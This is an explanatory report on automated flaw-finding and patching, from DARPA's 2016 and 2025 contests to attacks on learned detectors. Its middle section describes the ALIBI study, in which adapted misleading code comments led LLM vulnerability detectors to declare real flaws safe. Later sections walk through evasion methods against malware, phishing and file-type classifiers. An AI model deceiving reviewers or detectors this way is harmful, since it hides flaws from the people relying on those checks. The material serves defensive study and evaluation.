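The table combines the final scores from Team Shellphish with Davidson's ranking of the machines on each part of the formula.

| Machine | Score | Defence | Attack | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 6th | 6th | 1st |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 1st | 4th | 2nd |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 2nd | 1st | 5th |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 3rd | 3rd | 4th |
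| Galactica | 247,534 | 4th | 2nd | 6th |
| Jima | 246,437 | 7th | 7th | 3rd |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 5th | 5th | 7th |

Mayhem won although it came sixth of seven in both defence and attack. It patched only ten programs, which kept availability high. Its low rank in attack is misleading because it exploited ten programs in the first 49 rounds, more than any other machine, before a bug put it out of action for most of the second half.

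Mayhem lost little by being idle. An independent reanalysis of the published data compared every machine with a hypothetical one that submitted nothing throughout the final. In 24 consecutive rounds near the end, Mayhem scored exactly what this idle machine would have. Over the whole final, the idle machine would have collected about 258,500 points and come third, ahead of five of the seven finalists.

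That figure is an estimate based on the referee's scores, which the reanalysis did not verify, and on the assumption that any exploit that worked on at least one competitor would have worked on the idle machine. The reanalysis could not count exploits that failed only because every rival had already patched. Those exploits might have worked on an unpatched machine, so the true figure may be lower.

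In its own estimate, Team Shellphish treated a program as exploited in every round after the first success against anyone. This gave 255,678 points, still third place but only 1,226 points ahead of Mechanical Phish. Neither estimate allows for the extra points that rivals would have earned by exploiting an idle opponent. Third place is therefore uncertain, but most of the machines seem to have gained little or nothing overall from nine hours of work.

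A large part of the loss came from unnecessary patches. Mechanical Phish lost around 17,000 points in the rounds after it submitted patches. Team Shellphish calculates that Mechanical Phish would have scored 267,065 and come second if it had never patched. If it had patched each program only after launching its own exploit, once rivals might copy that exploit from the network traffic, it would have scored 271,506 and won. These simulations rest on similar assumptions, and the winning margin is small.

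Price and colleagues say that machines would have scored higher by patching a program as soon as a rival exploited it, but a machine first had to recognise the attack. Team Shellphish found this very difficult. Programs also crashed without anyone exploiting them, and replaying the traffic to check was complicated. The rules made attacks even harder to recognise because there was no penalty for launching useless exploits. Some machines launched them whenever they had no working exploit, and the extra traffic could hide the real attacks.

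Davidson's slides also estimate how much each machine gained by defending itself, minus what it lost by doing so. By these estimates, only Mayhem and Xandra gained more than they lost, though the slides do not explain the calculation.

### Patches that misled rival machines

After each patch, the referee let every other machine download the new version and look for remaining flaws. Several teams used this to plant misleading code in their patches.

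Mechanical Phish added code to its patches that recognised common analysis tools and made one of them hang. It also added code that created huge numbers of branches, so that symbolic execution would get stuck. It planted false leads, including an apparent leak of the secret memory page and an apparently easy way to take control of the program, neither of which could earn a rival any points. The organisers' live visualisation used the tool that hung, so it also broke for some of the patched programs.

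Team Shellphish considered such tricks serious enough that it never ran its heavier analysis on rivals' patches, and it knew of no team that did. But at least some machines must have examined rivals' patches, because a decoy worked on them. Price and colleagues describe a team that put a honeypot, a deliberate and easily found flaw, into most of its patched programs. The flaw was reachable when the program ran in common analysis environments, but not on the contest's hardware. An exploit would therefore succeed when a machine tested it on its own copy, but score nothing when submitted.

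Several rivals attacked the decoy, and this protected the team that planted it. *Effects of a Honeypot on the Cyber Grand Challenge Final Event* (Thompson, 2018) reports that some rivals abandoned working exploits to attack it. But the code that steered the program away from the decoy apparently contained a bug, which crashed the team's services many times and lowered its availability score.

The victims here were the attacking parts of the machines, but a rival could also influence the feedback that the defensive parts relied on. One team's exploits went into an endless loop after they scored, which used up processor time on the victim's server and slowed its other programs. Some machines automatically withdrew a patch when availability fell too low, so such a slowdown could in principle lead them to remove a patch that worked. Price and colleagues did not measure whether this ever happened.

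Mechanical Phish reacted that way without any attack. After it patched one program in round 39, the measured performance of all its previously patched programs collapsed, and it withdrew all their patches. According to the reanalysis, its score fell from 2,792 points in that round to 1,048 in the next. Team Shellphish blames interference between the referee's measurements. Price and colleagues describe what may be the same case, without naming the team, and attribute it to one program overloading the server that all the programs shared.

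A fixed rule, such as "submit the exploit that worked in the test" or "withdraw the patch if the program slows down", is enough to produce these effects without a learned component. Anyone who can guess the rule and influence the observation it depends on has some control over what the machine does.

### A simplified computer

In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), the programme's manager, Mike Walker, called the final "clear proof of principle" that machine-speed cyber defence is possible. There is good evidence for a narrow reading of that claim. The machines ran for nine hours without help, found flaws in unfamiliar binaries, proved them to a referee and installed patches. Davidson reports that they identified and patched versions of famous flaws, including the one behind the Slammer worm, in under five minutes. Even that speed would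 help against a worm as fast as Slammer mainly if the patch came before the outbreak.

The final is much weaker evidence than the qualifier that automatic patching beats leaving software alone. In the qualifier, the organisers tested every patch against exploits they had prepared, whereas in the final all attacks had to come from the other machines. Those machines successfully exploited only a quarter of the challenge sets, so most patches never faced a working attack they could have stopped. Price and colleagues suggest that prepared exploits would have given teams more reason to defend and demonstrated their patching better.

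DARPA had also made the task easier by designing a small operating system for the contest. It offered programs only seven services, such as sending data or reserving memory, while ordinary operating systems offer hundreds. Programs also could not store files. Many members of Team Shellphish thought this simplification did more than anything else to make the contest possible with the technology of the time.

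The programs were so small that even a modest patch would have added a large percentage to their size or running time, so the organisers padded them with an unneeded document and a pointless calculation. Teams could learn to remove the padding and use the saved space and time for general hardening, although the organisers had wanted to encourage repairs to the specific flaw.

Every program in the contest was guaranteed to contain at least one planted flaw. The referee also sent the machines regular reports on how well their patches worked, whereas a company has to find out for itself that an update has broken its payroll software. The contest did not test any defence against intruders who log in with stolen passwords.

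Mayhem competed against people at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, in the days after the final. It finished last of 15 teams with 72,047 points, compared with 73,368 for the next-lowest team and 113,555 for the winner. Walker had predicted that any result other than last place would be shocking (DARPA, 2016). Brumley, who also mentored the winning team, says Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. He recalls a line of code that the winning team's members suspected but could not exploit. Mayhem produced a working exploit for it because it could track a program state too complicated for a person to follow.

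Automated flaw-finding had already worked on ordinary software. Brumley describes a study in which an earlier version of Mayhem spent about five minutes on each of 37,391 programs for Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. It found 13,875 new bugs, and 250 of its exploits would have let an attacker run commands on the machine. But he reports no automatic patches for those programs. Later projects, including DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, took on the problem of repairing real software without breaking it.

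## Finding and patching flaws with language models

The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, moved the task to software in real use. The 2016 machines had worked without source code on small programs for an invented operating system. The new systems received the source code of open-source projects in C and Java, such as the file-transfer program curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and could query commercial language models. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the paper on the winning system, reports that the systems had almost no other internet access during the competition.

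The most detailed account of the contest is *SoK* (a label security researchers use for papers that survey a field), by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026). Its writers include organisers and members of several finalist teams, so they had the full contest data but also an interest in how the contest is seen. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Each could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, and the systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them modelled on old, real ones but written afresh so that a model couldn't reproduce the answer from its training data.

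A patch earned up to six points and a proof of vulnerability up to two, because a patch saves a developer more work. The organisers tested each patch against the proofs from all teams, whereas in the 2016 final most patches were never tested against a working attack. But the systems did not attack each other's patches.

The table gives the combined results of all teams. The semifinal results come from DARPA (2024), and the final results come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). A flaw counts if at least one system found it.

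| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws identified, but 43 is 68 percent of all 63 planted flaws and 80 percent of the 54 the systems found.

Nobody had planted the 18 real flaws, 12 of which were in Java projects and six in C. The systems produced 11 patches for real flaws, all in Java according to the organisers' slides, Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Later counts are higher, probably because developers confirmed more of the reports. Zhang and colleagues give 25 real flaws, of which the systems patched 12, and OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's open-source security group, gives 27. Nobody knows how many real flaws these projects contain, so the counts can't give a success rate.

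DARPA reports an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and a cost of about $152 per task. Its slides count any scoring success as a task, whether a proof, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a correct grouping of these, so the $152 covers much less than a finished repair. All teams together spent $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing the total by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 per flaw. A single team would have paid less, since several teams often worked on the same flaw.

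### What the models added to fuzzing

Most finalists searched for flaws by running fuzzers, as Mayhem and Mechanical Phish had done in 2016, while also having language models read the code and write inputs aimed at a suspected flaw.

To see how much fuzzing finds on its own, Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary fuzzers on the same programs for up to six hours per entry point. In three runs, the fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Six of the seven finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzers had missed. Zhang and colleagues credit most of this to the language models, since few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways, but they did not test this by switching the models off.

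The models helped most when an input had to follow strict rules. If a program reads compressed files, for example, a fuzzer that changes random bytes mostly produces files that won't unpack. A model can read the unpacking code and write a short script that builds the harmful content and then compresses it. Models also did well when checking a recent change instead of a whole project, because the change narrowed the search. They failed on flaws that could be reached only through several exact calculations, such as encrypting an input and then encoding it.

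Five teams also passed the models' attempts, including failed ones, to the fuzzers as starting points. Three teams passed information from the fuzzers back to the models, so that a model could work on an input that had reached the suspicious line without triggering the flaw.

Teams differed in how much they relied on models. Theori, which came third, said its system would still work without its non-AI parts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. 42-b3yond-6ug used models only for supporting jobs, such as writing starting inputs for its fuzzers, and still earned the second-highest score for proofs.

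The final ranking depended heavily on which systems kept running, so it doesn't settle the question. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits in second place. But Trail of Bits and Theori both stalled partway through, probably because one Wireshark task needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

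### One flaw, step by step

Suppose a program displays pictures. To calculate the memory a picture needs, it multiplies the width by the height, at one byte per pixel, and stores the result as a 32-bit number, which can't exceed 4,294,967,295. A picture of 70,000 by 70,000 pixels needs 4.9 billion bytes, so the stored number passes its maximum, starts again from zero and ends up at about 605 million. The program reserves only that many bytes and then writes far past the end of them.

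The finalists' systems would have handled this invented flaw roughly as follows.

1. A model or a conventional code scanner marks the multiplication as a candidate flaw. The system filters its list of candidates, because following up each one costs time and money.
2. A model writes a script that creates a picture file with these dimensions. The system opens the file in the program while a sanitizer is running, a tool that stops a program when it uses memory it shouldn't. The program crashes, and the file becomes the proof of vulnerability.
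3. A model reads the crash report, searches the code for the cause and proposes a patch.
4. The system builds the patched program. If that fails, the error message goes back to the model for another attempt.
5. The system opens the proof file again to check that the crash is gone, then runs the project's own tests to check that ordinary pictures still open. Some finalists also tried further proofs, fuzzed the patched program for a few minutes or had another model judge the patch.
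6. The system discards duplicates and submits the patch. Outside a contest, a developer would now read it and decide whether to accept it.

Three finalists could also write a patch without completing step 2, for flaws that are easy to see but hard to trigger. Step 5 then lacks its most specific test, so those teams submitted only a limited number of these patches, and only after a delay. The organisers' slides list 11 patches for real flaws, three of which came without a proof.

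### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

In the picture example, a model might propose a patch that rejects any picture wider than 65,535 pixels. The proof file no longer causes a crash, and the project's tests pass because they use small pictures. But a picture 50,000 pixels wide and 90,000 high needs 4.5 billion bytes, so the number still wraps around and the flaw remains. The patch also rejects a harmless panorama 80,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high, which the old program could open. A correct patch would calculate the size using a larger integer type and reject only pictures that don't fit.

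*PatchIsland* (2026) calls a patch "plausible" if it compiles, stops the proof and passes the tests, but warns that such a patch may only suppress the symptom. More automatic checks of the same type don't fully solve this. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) notes that replayed proofs, test suites and fuzzing can all pass while the defect remains reachable by another path through the program.

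Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave two simple repair agents a correct proof and crash report for each of the 63 planted flaws. One was a minimal agent taken from Team Atlanta's system, and the other was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool. Both used a model from early 2025. Experts then read every patch that passed the automatic checks.

| Agent | Flaws with a passing patch | Patches the experts judged wrong |
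|---|---|---|
| Minimal repair agent | 57 | 26 (46%) |
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) |

Some patches for infinite loops only capped the number of repetitions. One patch stopped a crash in an image library but produced wrong colours along the edges of pictures, and another introduced a memory leak.

The better finalists had lower error rates than the simple agents. About 16 percent of Team Atlanta's submitted patches were wrong, and 21 percent of Trail of Bits'. Shellphish had no wrong patches, perhaps because it filtered them strictly. Most of the patches submitted by Theori and another finalist, Fuzzing Brain, failed, largely in bursts on one or two tasks. These rates cover different sets of flaws from the experts' review, so the comparison with the simple agents is only approximate.

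Ordinary security patches are sometimes wrong too. An earlier survey of automated repair, also titled *SoK* (2025), cites a study in which about 12 percent of patches were defective, with 7 percent not fully fixing the flaw and 5 percent introducing a new one. If most of those patches were written by people, the best automated systems of 2025 were only somewhat worse than people.

Models have improved a lot since then. Zhang and colleagues mention Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, as a jump in both finding and repairing flaws. But incomplete patches still occur. *P2Patch* (October 2026) treats each accepted patch as a new target and uses an attacking program to look for a way around it. On 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java software, the attacker got around an accepted patch in 41 percent of runs. Repairing the patch again after each successful attack improved results on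 separate tests that the repair system had never seen, though *P2Patch* doesn't claim that the final patches are complete.

The two simple agents used $222 and $120 worth of language-model queries to produce all their patches, while checking the patches by hand took one person-week for each agent. Most of the cost of automated repair therefore comes from working out which patches to trust.

### Where people still approve patches

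Google's CodeMender carries out most of these steps as a commercial service. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) presented it as a research project in October 2025. Poireault (2026), in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, reports Google's claim that it has contributed 72 of CodeMender's fixes to open-source projects under human oversight. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026), two Google executives, announced a preview for customers on 21 July.

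According to Help Net Security's *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches* (2026), CodeMender scans a customer's code, builds an attack for each suspected flaw and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't do damage. It then writes a patch, and a second model checks whether the patch breaks anything else. A person must approve each change before it enters the customer's code.

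In November 2026 CodeMender was still in preview. Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026) reports that Google had added human checks before the agent writes files locally or runs commands, so a person now oversees the testing as well as the patch. The article also quotes Thales, a company that evaluated the tool, as seeing the potential to cut discovery time by over 95 percent. This is a customer's early estimate of the time saved in finding flaws, not in repairing them.

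Google's Mandiant business also keeps people involved in using a tool that only finds flaws. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a chain of agents that propose flaws and challenge each other's conclusions. A person reviews the initial search plan, and consultants later try to reproduce every confirmed finding by hand and discard those they can't. Mandiant says the tool found over 100 serious flaws in two days during one investigation, all of them verified. If so, the tool was fast enough to be useful even with manual checks, although Mandiant has specialists that most software projects lack.

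### Misleading comments and misleading code

Source code contains comments, which are notes for human readers that have no effect when the program runs. Whoever contributes the code also writes its comments, and outsiders can write bug reports, documentation and descriptions of proposed changes. A language model that reviews code may read all of this. An attacker can mislead the model with a false statement about the code, without inserting an instruction as in typical prompt injection.

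Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, tested this on four flaw detectors based on language models. Their attacker was a coding agent that contributed a new function that deliberately used a memory address without checking that it was valid. They built 125 such functions from real flaws that developers had since fixed. Each function had to compile and pass the project's available tests, so an ordinary automatic check would have accepted it.

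Each detector first reviewed the code without the misleading comment. If it found the flaw, an attacker running on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B used its explanation to identify the assumption the verdict depended on. The attacker then added a comment that contradicted this assumption and could revise the comment over five rounds. The code itself stayed the same. For comparison, Wu and Nita-Rotaru also tried one fixed comment that said only that the address was valid.

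The table shows how many of the flaws that each detector had correctly found it then declared safe.

| Detector | Underlying model | Fixed comment | Adapted comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | Qwen3-4B | 10.5% | 97.4% |
| VulnLLM-R | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3% | 91.2% |
| Vul-RAG | GPT-4o mini | 2.6% | 95.5% |
| VulTrial | GPT-4o | 17.3% | 100% |

The detectors usually dismissed the fixed comment as unproven. The adapted comments worked because they made claims about things the detectors couldn't see. They claimed, for example, that another part of the program guarantees a valid address, or that an analysis tool has already ruled out the flaw. The most successful style imitated a careful security analysis. Invented test results did worst because the detectors sometimes reasoned that tests don't cover every case.

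VulTrial has several agents debate each suspected flaw, with one assigned to defend the code. This is meant to reduce false alarms, but in this case the defending agent repeated the attacker's claim and the reviewing agents accepted it.

The attack flipped more than half of every detector's verdicts with about ten queries, and around 90 percent with 30. It also worked on a second type of flaw, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, with success rates between 73 and 100 percent.

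These numbers are close to a worst case because the attacker could query a private copy of the detector without limit and read its reasoning each time. That is realistic for an open-weight detector but harder with a hosted service that hides its reasoning or blocks suspicious users. The detectors also ran on small or older models, so the experiment doesn't show how often the attack would succeed against the best models of 2026.

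Attackers can also mislead a detector by changing the code. Wu and Nita-Rotaru describe two methods from 2025. Flashboom adds decoy functions to draw a model's attention away from the flaw, and CoTDeceptor repeatedly rewrites the code into more obscure forms that are meant to behave identically.

There is less evidence on false bug reports. The AI Cyber Challenge included 13 reports formatted like a code scanner's output, five of them false. The team 42-b3yond-6ug judged ten correctly and Shellphish nine. Team Atlanta accepted only reports that seemed to match one of its own proofs, but still accepted two of the false ones. The organisers had not tailored the reports to any particular system, and an attacker who did could presumably fool the systems more often.

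### Checks that don't rely on the text

The strongest defence against misleading code comments is to run the program. Comments can't change whether a file makes the program crash, so a file that crashes it proves the flaw exists. This is why CodeMender and most of the contest systems build such a proof.

But a missing proof doesn't show that the code is safe. A misleading comment could lead the model to skip attempting a proof, leaving the system with nothing to run. Some flaws are also hard to trigger or easy to overlook when triggered. In the AI Cyber Challenge, one flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that ran each input once discarded valid proofs. Detecting other flaws required a different sanitizer from the one most teams used.

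Independent tests help check a patch. They should be written by someone other than the author of the code or the patch, because a contributor who plants a flaw can also write tests that avoid it. *P2Patch* uses separate tests of this kind. Such tests still cover only a limited number of inputs, and they can miss a change in behaviour that nobody thought to test, such as the wrong colours in the image library.

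Wu and Nita-Rotaru also tried to keep comments from influencing the detector. They told it to distrust all comments, or gave it an analysis from a separate run with the comments removed, or had another model delete any comment whose claims it couldn't verify from the code. The table shows the attacker's success rate under each defence.

| Detector | Told to distrust comments | Separate analysis without comments | Unverifiable comments deleted |
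|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | 93.9% | 49.6% | 2.5% |
| VulnLLM-R | 93.8% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Vul-RAG | 42.3% | 49.5% | 0.4% |
| VulTrial | 99.0% | 96.2% | 0.6% |

The warning barely helped three of the four detectors, which often acknowledged it but still accepted the false claim. The separate analysis protected VulnLLM-R completely but hardly helped VulTrial, whose agents could still overturn the original verdict by arguing against it.

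Using a filter to delete comments looks by far the best defence, but its test was easier. Wu and Nita-Rotaru let the attacker adapt to the other two defences but tested the filter only on comments written beforehand. The filter is itself a language model reading the attacker's text, so an attacker who knew about it might find wording that gets through. Deleting every comment would prevent that, but Wu and Nita-Rotaru reject this because honest comments help models find flaws. Deleting every comment also wouldn't stop decoy functions or obscure code, which are part of the program itself.

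## How attacks are disguised from learned detectors

Evasion means changing an attack at the time of use so that a trained detector classifies it as harmless. For example, an attacker can add a misleading comment to flawed code, or disguise malware, phishing pages or network traffic. The attacker only needs to change the detector's input, not the detector itself or its training data.

Requiring human approval for each response does not help against evasion, because an analyst can only review a response after the detector has raised an alert, and a well-disguised attack does not trigger one.

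### The smallest change that works

A detector first turns a file into a list of numbers called features, such as its size or how many internet addresses it contains. It then calculates the score from these features. An attacker whose file has the features *x* looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

minimise size(δ), subject to score(*x* + δ) < threshold.

The size of a change can mean the number of features it alters or the work it takes. Attackers prefer small changes because every alteration takes effort and may break the attack. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) fix the set of permitted changes and look for the one that moves the file furthest towards the harmless class, instead of minimising the size of the change.

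An attacker who knows the detector's formula can calculate its gradient, which shows how much the score rises or falls when each feature changes slightly. The attacker can use the gradient to choose which features to change instead of guessing.

For example, suppose a simple detector looks for ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. It uses three features. The first, *a*, is 1 if the program encrypts many files and 0 if not. The second, *b*, is 1 if the program's code is compressed, which malware authors often do to hide it. The third, *c*, counts the well-known software components in the program. The detector raises an alarm if the score is 3 or more:

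score = 4*a* + 2*b* − 0.5*c*

| Version of the program | *a* | *b* | *c* | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ransomware | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| No longer encrypts files | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | No |
| Not compressed | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Not compressed, one more component | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | No |

The smallest change that avoids the alarm is to stop encrypting files, but then the program is no longer ransomware, so the attacker can only change *b* and *c*. Removing the compression isn't quite enough, so the attacker also adds a harmless component that the program never uses.

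### The disguised file still has to work

The second row of the table shows why evasion is harder in security than in image recognition. Someone trying to fool an image classifier can slightly change any pixel and still have a picture, but arbitrary changes to a malicious program may stop it from starting or from doing any damage.

Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish the problem space, which contains the actual files, web pages or traffic, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that represent them. An attacker can calculate a useful change in the feature space but usually has no formula for turning the new numbers back into a working program. So the attacker has to change the program and then check how its features changed.

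They name four constraints that a real attack has to satisfy:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker needs a way to make the change automatically. Adding code to a program is usually easier than removing it.
- **Preserved semantics.** The changed program must still do its work. No general method can prove that two programs behave identically, so attackers have to rely on tests.
- **Plausibility.** The result should look genuine to a person who inspects it.
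- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The disguise must survive any cleaning that the defender does first, such as deleting code that can never run.

These constraints often force further changes, whose effects Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. In the example, the extra component might be available only in compressed form. Adding it would set *b* back to 1 and make the score 4.5 instead of 2.5. The attacker would then need seven components in total to get below the threshold.

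Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a working disguise can exist only if a suitable change exists in the feature space. If a defender could show that no permitted change to the features lowers the score enough, that would prove that no real file could evade the detector. But a suitable change in the feature space doesn't guarantee a working disguise, because there may be no working program with the features that the attacker wants.

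They tested how much protection the constraints give, using about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. The main target was DREBIN, a linear detector like the one in the example but with thousands of features. Their program copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones and made sure the copied code never ran. They also attacked a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features.

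Every app the program produced evaded both versions, and producing one took minutes on average. However, the attacker in this experiment had full knowledge of the detectors, and the success rate excludes apps on which the code-copying software crashed. The researchers checked that the altered apps installed and started, but relied on the program's design to preserve the malicious behaviour and did not test it in each app.

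### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full model and can calculate gradients directly. This can happen when a company publishes its model or installs it on customers' machines.

An attacker without access to the detector's model can train a surrogate, which is a substitute model that does the same task. The attacker disguises the file so that the surrogate misses it, and hopes the real detector will miss it too. This often works because models trained on similar data tend to rely on similar patterns.

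Attackers who see only a detector's verdicts can still submit altered versions of a file and keep the changes that help. The number of submissions, or queries, is a common measure of the effort an attack takes. Someone who buys an antivirus program can query it at home as often as they like. Outsiders can't see the verdicts of a detector inside a company's network, and repeated attempts may attract attention.

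### The Cylance bypass of 2019

An early commercial case involved CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to separate malicious programs from harmless ones. In July 2019 the Australian security company Skylight Cyber announced that it could get most known malware past this network by adding text from a popular video game to the end of each file. The added text did not change what the malware did.

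According to SC Media, the model was biased towards the game because Cylance's programmers had whitelisted some of its files, perhaps to prevent false alarms. If so, their attempt to reduce false alarms gave anyone a way to make the model miss malware.

SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the bypass worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90 percent of a larger set of 384. Security Affairs' *BlackBerry Cylance addresses AI-based antivirus engine bypass* gives over 83 percent for the larger set. Skylight's analysis, bypass and blog post took about a week in total. Skylight did not warn Cylance beforehand because it did not regard the problem as an ordinary software flaw.

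BlackBerry (2019), which owns Cylance, disputed that the bypass was universal, saying the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The company had already fixed the scoring on its own servers and promised an update for customers' machines within days. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning from the CERT Coordination Center, lists the affected versions as those from before 21 July, three days after Skylight's announcement. BlackBerry later asked SE Labs, an independent testing organisation, to check the fix.

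BlackBerry's objection affects how to interpret the results, because Skylight measured how often the neural network gave the wrong verdict, and another component might still have stopped some of these programs when they ran. But a customer who relied mainly on the network's verdict had much less protection than the product's normal detection rate suggested.

### Phishing pages that looked almost the same

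A phishing page has to fool both a detector and a person, so an attacker can't change the page's appearance much. *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (Miao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this limit protected users of Google's Chrome browser.

Chrome checked a page in three stages. It compared the address with a list of known phishing sites, scored features of the address, page structure and wording, and then ran an image classifier on a screenshot. The classifier gave 19 scores, one for harmless pages and one for each of 18 types of phishing page, which were probably imitations of well-known sites such as Amazon. An earlier study had shown how to evade the second stage, and its method still worked, so Miao and colleagues concentrated on the images.

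Chrome's classifier ran on the user's computer, so the researchers could extract the whole model, only about 3 megabytes, from the browser. They converted it into a form that let them calculate gradients and then altered the screenshots slightly. Chrome shrank each screenshot to 48 by 48 pixels before classifying it, so they also had to find changes to the full-size page that would survive the shrinking.

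The test used 135 real phishing pages that the classifier had detected. After the changes, it detected none of them, though they still looked much the same to a person. Two simple defences were enough to detect most of the altered pages. The result applies to the classifier in use at the time. The first stage would still have blocked any page whose address was already on Google's blocklist.

Participants in the 2021 MLSEC contest had much less information. They had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues report in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) that the winners needed 320 queries and the third-place team 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing and web pages.

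The third-placed team submitted a solution first, and the winners submitted last. Counting queries alone therefore leaves out how long an attack takes. A criminal who can query a detector freely might prefer to use twice as many queries and finish earlier.

### Changing 13 bytes to mislead Gmail

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Magika, a neural network that Gmail uses to identify file types rather than to detect malware. Gmail receives too many attachments to run every scanner on each one. It first checks for signatures of known malware, then determines the file type so that it can send the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDF documents. Magika is one of the programs that determine the file type, and Google had also published it as open-source software.

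If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF as another file type, Gmail may send it to a scanner that isn't designed to find malicious PDFs. The attacker then doesn't have to evade the PDF scanner, which would be harder than evading Magika.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from its beginning, middle and end. The researchers used 1,130 files of 113 types and calculated which bytes to change. In their first test, which did not require the files to still work, changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify about 90 percent of them.

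They then repeated the attack on seven common formats, including PDF and Word documents, and changed only parts that don't affect how the file works. Reaching 90 percent now took 13 changed bytes, and with more changes every file evaded Magika. This restriction therefore made the attack only slightly harder. Most of the formats they examined leave room for over a thousand harmless changes near the beginning of the file.

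The 90 percent figure measures how often Magika chose the wrong type, not how many malicious emails got through. The researchers demonstrated one example of the full route through Gmail, with Google's permission. They chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs did not recognise, disguised its type and sent it to an account of their own, where Gmail delivered it.

Nasr and colleagues also had to remove the ".pdf" ending from the file's name, because Gmail seemed to send any file with that ending to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika classified it. Without the ending, the file might not open on some victims' computers, and some victims might become suspicious. This file-name rule made the attack less practical but didn't stop it. Google has since changed the system, and Nasr and colleagues report that the attacks they describe no longer work on it.

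### Whether real attackers do this

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that criminals rarely bother with gradients because they have easier ways to reach the same goal. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm caused by AI systems, and found no case that involved gradients.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* also uses data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to review by hand. The vast majority simply differed from anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small number of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades. The material published with the paper includes screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

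This sample can't show whether real attackers compute gradients, because it contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. If an attacker had optimised a page until the detector confidently called it harmless, nobody would have sent it for review. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that real attackers don't have the gradients of an installed network intrusion detector, and that companies don't let outsiders query it. The traffic features also depend on each other. For example, sending extra packets to change the packet count may also change the amount of data and the length of the connection. According to the paper, the most practical form of attack is to make simple changes without any knowledge of the detector.

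*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion, especially for detectors whose models change over time. Such a model may respond differently a month after an attacker has studied it.

Nasr and colleagues accept that calculating gradients is rarely the easiest way to defeat a detector, but present Gmail as an exception. Google had published Magika, the exact model Gmail was using, and misleading it was easier than building a PDF that could fool the specialised scanner. Chrome's classifier is a similar exception because anyone could extract it from the browser. Pierazzi has contributed to both sides of this debate, co-writing *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* as well as a 2019 paper describing disguised malware sold as a service as a realistic threat.

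The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much effort the attacks take, which depends on whether attackers can get the model and whether something simpler works. This matters less to the defender than it may seem, because a phishing page that evades a detector through an old trick does as much harm as one that evades it through optimisation. However, a defence against gradient-based attacks won't stop the old trick.

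Attacks without gradients may also be getting easier. In Wu and Nita-Rotaru's experiment, the language model adapted misleading comments by itself, and the MLSEC teams needed human expertise for that sort of work. However, the model had access to the detector's reasoning, which most attackers don't have.

### Training on disguised attacks

The best-known defence is adversarial training. While training the detector, its developers repeatedly generate disguised versions of the training examples and teach the model to classify those correctly too. As a formula, they look for the model that minimises

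average over the training examples of [ max over permitted δ of error(*x* + δ) ].

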